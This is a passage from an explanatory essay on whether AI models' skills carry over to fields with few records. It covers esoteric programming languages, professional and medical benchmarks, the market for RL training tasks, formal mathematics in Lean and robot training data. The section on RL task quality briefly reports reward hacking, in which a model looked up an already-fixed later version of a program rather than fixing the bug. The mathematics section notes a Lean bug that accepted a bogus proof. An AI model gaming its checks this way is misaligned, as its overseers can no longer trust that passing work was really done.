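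The logs show that the best models often solved Brainfuck and Befunge-98 problems by writing Python programs to generate the code, then running the output and correcting the Python. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 Brainfuck problems out of 80 to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code. Skill in a well-documented language carried over to an obscure one because the models could use the first to write the second. Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 36 per cent of the Brainfuck problems, far more than it had with documentation alone.

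Weaker models didn't find the method, and telling them about it hardly helped. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of the strategy, but 64 with a small library of Python helper code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, improved only from 4 to 7 with the library. So some models can make much more use of a little material than others, as Davidson's argument requires.

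Ordinary tests can hide this difference. The six models all scored between 73 and 80 per cent on the bug-fixing test SWE-benchVerified, but their averages on the strange languages ranged from 11 to 99.7 per cent. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was within 3 percentage points of Opus on the ordinary test but 76 points behind it on the strange languages. Good results in a field with many records are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well in a field with few. A company that wanted to develop an algorithm that learns quickly, as Davidson proposes, would do better to test it on tasks like those in the strange languages.

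The strange languages have two advantages for a learner that nursing lacks. The problems were standard exercises, such as sorting a list, that the models could already solve, so they only had to express the solutions in a new language. They could also run their code through the interpreter as many times as needed and get an exact result within moments.

### Professional work

Professional work is harder to test, because two professions differ in much more than the number of records they leave. Researchers can at least write new tasks, so that a model can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI did this for GDPval, which covers more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes how it works. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write the tasks, many of which take a person several hours. One task is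 to fill in a tax return for an invented taxpayer, and another is to prepare slides for a holiday resort. Experts then compare a model's work with a human professional's and choose the better one.

The leading model in January 2026 was GPT-5.2. The experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's about 71 per cent of the time. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so this is a minimum for what AI systems can do now. However, the test gives the model a clear request and all the documents it needs, whereas an accountant usually has to find out what the client wants and which receipts are missing. Kourabi and Patel consider many of the tasks unusually specific.

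A high score on GDPval doesn't show that skill has carried over from fields with more records, because the company may have trained its model on thousands of similar tasks. Using new tasks in the test only keeps the model from memorising the answers. To write training tasks, AI companies hire the same kinds of professionals that OpenAI hired to write the test. According to Kourabi and Patel, when a company advertises better slides and spreadsheets, the improvement comes directly from more RL on those products. To measure whether skill carries over, a company would have to train a model on some of GDPval's 44 occupations and test it on the others.

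Some of the most impressive results come from medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The study compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

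Hard diagnosis is a well-recorded field, even though a doctor may never see a patient with a particular rare disease. Other doctors have seen such patients and written about them, and a model can read far more of those reports than any person could. Diagnosis from a written description is close to the best case for learning from text, because the physician's questions, the test results and the diagnosis are all words or numbers, and the literature explains how they are related. The study is strong evidence that a model can combine what it has read to solve a new case, but much weaker evidence about skills that medical journals hardly record, such as noticing that a patient is hiding something.

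In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. It also found errors in the human solutions, and several answers the researchers had first marked wrong turned out to be right. The model could not have looked up the answers, but physicists have published the methods in great detail, and the answer to a well-defined calculation follows from its premises. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can go beyond the published examples in a field with rich records, but it doesn't test whether the model could do the same in a field where nobody has written down the methods.

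These results weaken the version of Reed's argument in which a model can do only what it has practised almost exactly, since such a model would not solve 49 out of 50 new research problems. How widely a skill spreads seems to depend on what the new task shares with the old ones. A new physics problem uses many of the same methods as published problems, and Brainfuck programs use the same algorithms as Python programs, but it is harder to say what nursing shares with physics or programming.

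### What companies buy when skill does not carry over

When a model is bad at something, an AI company can buy reinforcement learning (RL) environments for it to practice in, or pay experts for demonstrations, as OpenAI has done with former investment bankers. At the bankers' reported rate of $150 an hour, 1,000 demonstrations of ten hours each would cost $1.5 million.

More than 35 young companies make these environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Some copy popular websites for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Professionals in the field then write the tasks, the expected solutions and the rules for marking. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, one of the largest suppliers of these professionals, takes in close to $1 billion a year. In September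 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

Programming has an advantage here too, because software can turn its public records into tasks almost automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that searched 450,000 proposed changes to public programs. It kept 21,336 as tasks, each with a clear description and tests that failed before the change and passed after it. Commissioning the same number of tasks would cost between $4 million and $43 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted. Demand for programming tasks is high, and Kourabi and Patel think it is leading companies to buy failed start-ups for their private code.

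In most other fields people have to write the tasks, and it is easy to write bad ones. A model may find a way to score well without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. One model that was supposed to fix a bug looked up a later version of the program in which someone had already fixed it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said reward hacking was their main worry about quality. One founder told them that experts aren't hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is difficult. McIntyre, whose company needs specialists in prompt injection, had complained of a shortage of experts, so the difficulty of finding them probably varies by field. Some contractors also use language models to write the tasks, so the buyer may get tasks that its own model could have written.

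Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, explain why a company might pay a lot for a single task. Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times in a training run and produces 500,000 tokens in each attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the computing costs

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task.

If the company uses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400 on computing. A $100 task would then be a false economy, because a badly made one wastes 24 times its price.

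The result depends on some generous assumptions. The 64 attempts come from the training of DeepSeek-R1, and the $15 is what xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model. A company pays less than that for its own computing, though it gives up the chance to sell it. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast by Erdil and colleagues, who said that attempts at the hardest tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens at the time and expected this to grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens, the five runs would cost $480.

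Erdil and colleagues wrote this for their own company, Mechanize, which sells such tasks. They predicted that AI companies would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, $2,000 was still near the top of the usual range, although a few complicated programming tasks cost $20,000.

### What the purchases show about generalisation

Reed and Dwarkesh Patel both take such purchases as a sign that skills don't spread by themselves. Some details of the market support this view. Mathematics was one of the first subjects for RL because its tasks are cheap to make. But one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Demand for office tasks, such as filing expenses and updating customer records, is growing quickly, so companies apparently don't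 expect models to learn these tasks from practice at mathematics.

Other details suggest that buyers count on some skill carrying over. A researcher told Barber and Denain that the tasks in a set should resemble one another and draw on common skills. That advice makes sense only if practice on one task helps with the others. Companies also buy copies of a few hundred websites to train models that will use millions of others.

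Exclusive contracts are more ambiguous evidence. They cost four or five times as much as ordinary ones, which might mean the buyer doesn't expect rivals' models to pick up the skill another way. But the seller of an exclusive dataset gives up sales to all other customers, and since only a handful of companies buy on this scale, those lost sales could explain the price by themselves.

The total is also too small to show much about whether skills spread. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. At that scale, spending $1 billion on environments would be worthwhile even if it made the computing only somewhat more productive. Mechanize's arithmetic similarly implies that when a model's attempts at a task cost more than the task itself, a company should buy good tasks whether skills spread widely or hardly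 at all.

If no skill carried over, AI companies would have to supply tasks for every office skill separately. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or 500 to 5,000 for each of 1,000 occupations. The K2 Team used 5,600 for all of its RL in knowledge work. The largest AI companies could therefore probably afford the tasks, and the harder part would be managing the many thousands of people who write and check them.

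The calculation covers only work people do on a computer. A company can copy Slack for $300,000 and run thousands of copies at once, but it can't copy a patient or a batch of dough that way.

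## Formal mathematics: few records but an exact checker

Formal mathematics is a good test of whether AI systems can make the data they lack. In this field, people write proofs that a computer can check, and a company can run as many copies of the checker as its computers allow. For a long time the field had very few records for a model to learn from, and in July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) named training data as one of the limits on AI in mathematics. Since then, AI systems have written far more Lean, the most popular language for such proofs, than people have.

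### What a formal proof is

Mathematicians usually write proofs for one another and leave out steps that any trained reader can supply. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in a programming language. A program called a proof assistant can then check that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, as Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains.

To write a proof in Lean, the user starts with a goal and enters short commands, called tactics, that change the goal or split it into smaller ones. Suppose the goal is to show that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One tactic assumes that P and Q are true. Another splits the goal into proving Q and proving P, which both follow from the assumption. Lean builds a complete proof from the tactics, and a part of the program called the kernel checks it. The kernel needs only the rules of logic and a few axioms, so it can check a proof unlike any that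 a person has written.

Models had little Lean to learn from. *The Stack*, a collection of public code used for pre-training, held more than 700 gigabytes of Python but only 322 megabytes of Lean, a ratio of over 2,000 to one, according to *Llemma* (2023), a report on a language model for mathematics. Even now, Mathlib, the main human-written library of Lean proofs, has only 2.36 million lines, according to Asher and Pellegrino's *Lean Census* (November 2026).

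### How AlphaProof made its own data

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built in 2024, is the best-documented early example of a system that made most of its own proofs. Its scores are now out of date, but *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of its training.

They first pre-trained a network of 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, going over it roughly 50 times. Then they trained it on about 300,000 steps from the proofs in Mathlib, each pairing a goal with the tactic a person had used. These tactics totaled only 5 million tokens, about a fortieth of the number of words Dwarkesh Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood.

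AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, and experts had written only about 3,500 suitable ones in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate ordinary problems into Lean, starting from about 2,500 translations by experts. The model produced many versions of each problem, turning about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, it translated 60 per cent correctly. The wrong translations were still useful because a mistranslated problem is usually a different problem that also has a definite answer.

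The training then repeated one cycle. A scheduling program picked a statement and randomly chose whether AlphaProof would try to prove or disprove it. The network suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained, while a search program tried the most promising tactics in Lean. If Lean accepted a complete proof or disproof, AlphaProof added its steps to the training data, and it discarded failed attempts. Training on this new data enabled the network to prove slightly harder statements in the next cycle. In each training batch, 90 per cent of the data came from AlphaProof's own proofs and 10 per cent from Mathlib.

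Training on the human proofs took about 10 days of work by a single TPU, Google's AI chip. Translating the problems took about 100,000 such days, and the main cycle took about 80,000. Making the missing data and learning from it therefore took about 18,000 times as much computing as learning from the existing proofs.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeated the whole procedure on a small scale. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of one problem, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could solve the original. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 189 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

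| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

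AlphaProof did much worse in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. With the most computing power, it solved 20 per cent of the past Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 73 per cent in algebra and 76 per cent in number theory. The translation model was also weaker there, getting 33 per cent right in combinatorics and 81 per cent in algebra. The experts failed on their first day of trying to write one of the 2024 combinatorics problems in Lean. The pattern suggests that an exact checker helps less where problems are hard to state in the checker's language, though combinatorics may simply be harder for AI.

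### Why a learner needs some early successes

The cycle can't start if every attempt fails. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^64. When one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, that chance is about 0.6 per cent, so a company would usually pay for 64 attempts and learn nothing. At a 3 per cent success rate, about the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, the chance is 86 per cent.

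A success rate can easily fall to one in 10,000 when a task has many steps. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right 40 per cent of the time, it completes about one proof in 10,000. An untrained language model has even worse odds. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that it would need around 300,000 guesses for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one correct next token.

Several things made AlphaProof more likely to find complete proofs. It started with some skill from pre-training and the Mathlib proofs. The 80 million statements included easy ones, and the scheduler favoured those that AlphaProof had solved in only some recent attempts. Lean also rejected invalid tactics at once, so the search could try again from the same point instead of starting over. In the ten-step example, four tries at each step would raise the chance of a complete proof from 0.01 per cent to about 25 per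 cent, if the search could identify which valid steps were useful. The network's estimate of the remaining work helped with this, but not reliably.

### How little a pass or fail reveals

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that success can also teach a model very little for the computing it uses. In pre-training, a model receives the correct answer at every token, which provides at most 16 bits of information and about 3 bits for most of the training. In RL graded only as pass or fail, it receives at most one bit for an entire attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and a hundred times less for an attempt of a million. Ord estimates that RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

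A pass-or-fail result provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information on average, where p is the probability of a pass. This reaches its maximum of one bit when a pass and a fail are equally likely. At one success in 10,000, it is about 0.0015 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure.

Ord warns against taking these numbers too literally. They are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Some information is also more useful than other information, and whether a proof works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also sometimes give partial credit.

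AlphaProof is also far from Ord's worst case, because its network trained on every tactic in each proof it found, and Lean had responded to each tactic along the way. A commenter on Patel's blog makes a similar point about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo's network learned to imitate the choices of a search that looked many moves ahead, which the commenter estimates gave it hundreds of bits per game instead of one.

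Ord's argument is mainly about the cost of computing, so it doesn't show that a field with few records must wait for more of them. But it suggests that RL will be expensive for long tasks with a single result at the end, such as running a project for a month. Ord also suspects that RL makes models very good at what they practise without making them much better at anything else. He recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari program would use what it had learned in one game to play another, but found that training on one game usually hindered it in another. If he is right, a company would need a checker in each field, not just mathematics, which would support Reed's argument.

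### From competition problems to whole theories

AI systems can now formalise some of the longest proofs in mathematics. In August 2026 dozens of AI agents, all copies of an Anthropic model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had begun the same task in 2024 and expected it to take years.

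People gave the agents very little mathematical help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. But people also solved an important organisational problem. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which and what remains to be proved.

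The agents followed a cycle similar to AlphaProof's. They proposed intermediate theorems, tried to prove them, and added the ones Lean accepted to a shared collection for later proofs. They usually checked first that a theorem was true, because Lean's rejection of one proof doesn't show whether a valid proof exists. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement, and another caught the mistake by working through an example. Anthropic used a general-purpose model and has not said how much of its skill came from practice with Lean, so it is unclear whether the result is due to RL.

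In October, the company Axiom completed an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, not counting many minor errors. One of the 34, in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, required a different argument from the published one.

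韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a group of 15 people took six years to formalise one part of this classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, by hand. A team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalise that theorem and three others in about seven months, finishing in August 2026. Less than three months later, Axiom's agents had formalised the whole classification.

The proofs from Anthropic and Axiom contain about 24 times as many lines as Mathlib, so Lean code is no longer scarce, but line counts overstate how much a model could learn from it. Asher and Pellegrino compared four other AI-written libraries with human-written ones. The median AI proof was 22 to 49 tokens long, compared with 10 to 17 for the human proofs. The AI systems also marked 14 to 37 per cent of their results and definitions as private, which prevents other files from using them, compared with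 1 to 4 per cent for people. People's one-off proofs are also longer, so the difference in length may partly reflect what the proofs are for, but people don't mark more results as private in one-off work. Lean accepts any valid proof, however clumsy, so training a system only on Lean's verdicts does little to encourage proofs that others can build on.

### Whether mathematics was ever short of data

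All of these projects drew on a huge human literature. AlphaProof started with a million problems written by people in ordinary language. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem followed a published, simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from 1995, and adapted 106 files from human Lean projects. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom's staff gave their agents an initial plan based on 139 papers and books, and the finished work lists 715. So it is fair to object that mathematics was never really short of data. It had few formal proofs, but its informal ones already covered the subject, much as Python programs covered the algorithms that GPT-5.4 later wrote in Brainfuck.

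The objection is largely right about the two great formalisations, but it doesn't explain how AI systems prove results that nobody had proved before. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes two recent examples. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten more problems, most of which had been open for decades, each with a proof in Lean. The models had learned from the existing literature, which didn't contain these answers.

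AlphaZero is a cleaner test because it used no human games. It started with the rules and a network that chose moves roughly at random. At each turn, a search looked ahead, using the network to decide which moves to explore. After each game, the network trained to predict both the moves the search had selected and the final result. The improved network guided a better search in the next games. AlphaZero became better than any person at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

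A program can learn chess from nothing because games produce useful results even between terrible players. Some random chess games end in checkmate, and a program that plays itself always has an equally strong opponent. Every position it needs also follows from one starting position. Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no such starting position, which is why AlphaProof needed so many problems from people. AlphaProof also had no equally weak opponent to beat, and a program that typed random tactics into Lean would almost never prove anything interesting.

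AlphaProof therefore got its first successes and a supply of problems from human records, but the checker let it improve further than it could have from those records alone. Nursing and plumbing also have textbooks, which might give a model some first successes too, but they have no checker like Lean.

### What another field would need

A field would need a checker that measures what people care about, and even Lean does this only in part. Kallel and El Louadi stress that Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, one statement allowed a constant to vary between arrangements when it should have been the same for all. For OpenAI's ten results, the statements people must read are 379 times shorter than the proofs, but they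 include 218 new definitions that only specialists can judge.

The checker also has to withstand reward hacking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof only a few lines long. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Anthropic ran its own proof through two independent checkers, while few other fields have even one this reliable.

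A model may need millions of attempts, so each must be quick, inexpensive and harmless. A failed proof uses some computing time, while a failed treatment can kill a patient and may take years to show its effects. A field also needs a large supply of tasks. In mathematics, a model can write the tasks itself and still learn something true from badly written ones, but it would learn bad medicine from a simulated patient who responds to drugs incorrectly.

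Finally, the computer has to contain everything that decides whether an attempt succeeds. Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a single-player game in a perfect simulation. Programming comes fairly close to meeting this condition, although a test catches only the faults its author thought of. Bookkeeping partly meets it, because a program can confirm that the accounts balance but not that a receipt is genuine. Simulated robots can practise cheaply and without hurting anyone, but a simulator only approximates the friction, weight and softness of real objects.

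## Robotics: collecting data that never existed

Developers of language models started with decades of text that people had written for other reasons. Hardly anyone had a reason to record how a hand tightens when a wet glass begins to slip, so robotics started with almost none of the data its models need. Companies are now collecting that data, and their results show how fast a field can build a large dataset from almost nothing and how much that data improves robots' skills.

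### What a robot has to learn from

Most current robot models take in camera images, an instruction such as "put the shoes on the rack" and the position of the robot's arms, and produce the next second or two of movement. To train such a model on examples, a developer needs recordings that pair camera images with arm movements. Recordings of touch and force would help too, because a firm grip on a paper cup can look the same as a crushing one until the cup gives way.

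Ordinary video of people leaves much of this out. It shows a hand closing round a jar but not how hard the hand squeezes, and a flat picture gives only a rough idea of how far away the hand is. O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that such video also contains nothing about the limits of a particular robot's motors.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from learning hand movements as well as video in *Open-HumanWAM*. They trained two models on the same 1,000 hours of eye-level video of people using their hands. One model learned only to predict the video, while the other also learned to predict the hands' movements in about half of it. Both then had the same further training with a simulated robot. Against unfamiliar backgrounds, the video-only model succeeded 13 per cent of the time and the other model 35 per cent.

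The record of the movements was crude, with only eight numbers for each hand at each moment: three for the wrist's position, four for its orientation and one for how far the hand was open. None of these measures force, so a model can't learn from them how hard to grip.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, estimates how much data robots lack. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited a calculation by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many people and robots had taken just under a year to record. At that rate, collecting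 as much robot data as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years.

The figure is easy to reproduce for text alone. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. That is about 16 trillion tokens, somewhat less than the K2 Team's 22 trillion.

This calculation measures the data language models have used, which may be very different from what robots need. Goldberg suspects that robots need more, because physical work is more complicated than text. But developers no longer train robot models from scratch. Ma and colleagues began with networks that had already learned to generate video, and others begin with models trained on text and pictures. Such a model can already recognise a shoe, so it has less to learn from robot recordings.

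The same journal published a debate among roboticists on whether data will solve robotics. The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), an interview with Goldberg, describes two camps. One believes that enough data will produce fully capable humanoid robots without the older tools of engineering. Goldberg says it includes many younger researchers, as well as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and the chipmaker NVIDIA. He says most roboticists still rely on physics, mathematics and explicit models of a robot's surroundings.

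Goldberg accepts the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that methods which learn from data have overtaken hand-built ones, and he expects learning methods to produce general-purpose robots eventually. He disagrees with the data camp about how soon. In September 2025 he said humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years. He wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, and then to collect data from those robots as they work. He has a financial interest in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discussed the data shortage again in January, shortly before the largest collections began to grow very quickly.

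### Where robot data can come from

In remote operation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but eight hours of work produce at most eight hours of data, and every operator needs a robot. Recording 100,000 years of data (876 million hours) in a single year would take about 440,000 people working 2,000 hours each.

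These recordings also tend to come from a small range of tasks and places. When Ma and colleagues increased their robot recordings from 8,475 to 14,618 hours, the success rate in altered simulated scenes stayed at 71 per cent. Adding 45,938 hours of recordings of people raised it to 74 per cent.

A hand-held gripper lets people collect data without a robot. A person carries it through a real home or shop and uses it to pick things up, so the recording shows how a robot-like hand moved. These devices are usually called *UMI*, short for Universal Manipulation Interface. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports that such recordings could replace remote operation for teaching a robot a particular task. Head-mounted cameras are even simpler, because people work with their own hands and software estimates where the hands are. Reka, an AI company, pays people to film their household routines and has released 10,865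 hours of the footage.

Since these recordings contain no robot, developers usually add a second stage of training. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained the model described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. It then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours, 7,200 of them from its own robots, to adapt it to a robot's body and to the way people give instructions.

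Software also makes mistakes when estimating hand positions. Ma and colleagues began with 104,000 hours of video and threw away more than half, because the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped about or nothing was happening. Internet video with estimated wrist positions made up more than 80 per cent of the hours they kept, and training on the collection made robots considerably better. Goldberg had called movements extracted from internet video too imprecise for robots to learn from, and he didn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. But movements that are too imprecise for a robot to copy can apparently still prepare it to learn from better examples.

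Simulation requires only computing power, and a robot can practise there thousands of times faster than people can in the physical world, according to Scientific American. Goldberg agrees that it works well for walking, flying and backflips. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, faster than any person has. The best robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds.

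Handling objects is harder to simulate because very small errors matter. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Simulators have improved since he wrote. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, describes software that models cables, cloth and the way a strawberry deforms in a gripper. The company MicroAGI uses it to train a robot arm to swap network cables. But cables and sockets come in standard shapes that an engineer can measure in advance, unlike the contents of a stranger's kitchen.

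Robots that earn money produce data at no extra cost, and the data include the failures that matter to customers. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years, which gave the company 22 years of recordings, or about 193,000 hours. That is nearly twice the size of Xiaomi's hand-held collection, but almost all of it shows a robot sorting packages. A company also needs a robot worth buying before it can collect data this way.

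Some companies now have one. NVIDIA reports that Skild AI, a robotics company that uses its software, was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year ten months after its first commercial deployment. Skild has more than 60 deployment partnerships, in areas including manufacturing, inspection and food preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor blamed safety for the slow progress of self-driving cars. A dropped parcel is much less serious than a crash, so warehouse robots may be able to improve faster than the cars did.

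### From one year of data to more than a hundred

The largest collections have grown much larger since Goldberg's editorial. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported on DreamDojo, a system that a team led by NVIDIA had trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours followed in July. In October NVIDIA announced Human 1M, which combines video from three synchronised cameras with 3D hand tracking, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026). Docca puts the public part at 100,000 hours. O'Shei, citing a post by NVIDIA, puts the whole collection at one million, and 凤凰网 reports that the company shares the full set only with its partners. Ma and colleagues mention another project, Dyna-2, that has also trained on a million hours.

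| Collection | Reported | Hours | Years of non-stop recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set of robot data | August 2025 | about 8,800 | 1 |
| DreamDojo, video of people | February 2026 | 44,000 | 5 |
| Xiaomi, hand-held grippers | July 2026 | over 100,000 | over 11 |
| NVIDIA's Human 1M, video of people with hand tracking | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 |

So the largest collection grew more than a hundredfold in 15 months. It now holds 114 years of data, but Goldberg's figure is still nearly 900 times larger.

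Nearly all of this growth came from recordings of people. Goldberg's one year of data was video paired with commands to a robot, and published collections of that kind have hardly grown. Xiaomi collected 7,200 hours (ten months) with its own robots, and Ma and colleagues assembled 14,618 hours (20 months) from eight sources. If robots need to learn mainly from robots, the gap is almost as wide as it was.

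If recordings of people are good enough, money could close the gap. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion, not including cameras and checking the recordings. Davidson's plan to record 1,000 workers for four months in each of 3,000 jobs would produce about two billion hours, more than twice Goldberg's total. That plan is ambitious, since all of NVIDIA's million hours would cover only one or two of the 3,000 jobs.

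### Whether hours are the right measure

Ma and colleagues tested how much extra video helps by pre-training models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of video of people. They then trained each model on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated table-top tasks, such as stacking things and passing an object from one hand to the other. The demonstrations all used a tidy scene with fixed lighting. The tests used either the same scene or one with new backgrounds, clutter, different lighting and a slightly higher or lower table.

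The video of people helped the robot mostly when the scene had changed. In the familiar scene, the success rate stayed between 87 and 89 per cent however much video was used. In the altered scenes, it was 8 per cent with no video of people, 22 per cent after 100 hours, 32 per cent after 5,000 and 43 per cent after 50,000. Between 100 and 50,000 hours, each tenfold increase added about 8 percentage points on average.

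At 8 points for each tenfold increase, going from 50,000 hours to Goldberg's 876 million would raise success in the altered scenes to only about 77 per cent, and a projection over four more powers of ten is unreliable. Ma and colleagues reached 69 per cent with the same 50,000 hours by refining the training procedure, which included some video from wrist cameras. Another of their models reached 85 per cent with slightly less video of people, but it had a larger network, 14,618 hours of robot recordings and a picture of how the finished task should look. In this test, better methods and a little robot data did as much as an impossible quantity of extra video might have done.

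The variety of the recordings also matters. In one set of experiments, Ma and colleagues increased the number of tasks and places along with the hours, from 62 tasks in 222 places at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks in 2,953 places at 5,000. In another, they kept the full range of tasks and places at every size, so the smaller collections had very few examples of each. Success rose faster with added hours when variety grew too. Both sets ended with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper rise implies that the narrow collections did worse at the start. The fitted lines suggest that, at 100 hours, success against new backgrounds was roughly 8 points higher when the recordings covered all 2,288 tasks than when they covered 62.

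An hour of video of people can even be worth more than an hour of a robot at work. A model pre-trained on 1,000 hours of people scored 26 per cent in the altered scenes, against 22 per cent for one pre-trained on 5,000 hours of robots. Variety probably explains this too, since a person with a camera can walk into another room much more easily than a company can move a robot there. A total in years, such as Goldberg's, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks and places it covers, because it measures only quantity and much of what robots lack is coverage.

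Recordings of people also reduce the number of robot demonstrations a developer needs. Against new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of these recordings did better after five demonstrations per task than a model without that training did after 50. NVIDIA's newest robot model, GR00T 2, succeeded 71 per cent of the time across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95 per cent after five, according to Docca. Davidson expects this kind of quick learning, although here it follows a great deal of preparation. NVIDIA's million hours are about 11 times the number a sixteen-year-old has spent awake.

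### Unfamiliar homes and objects

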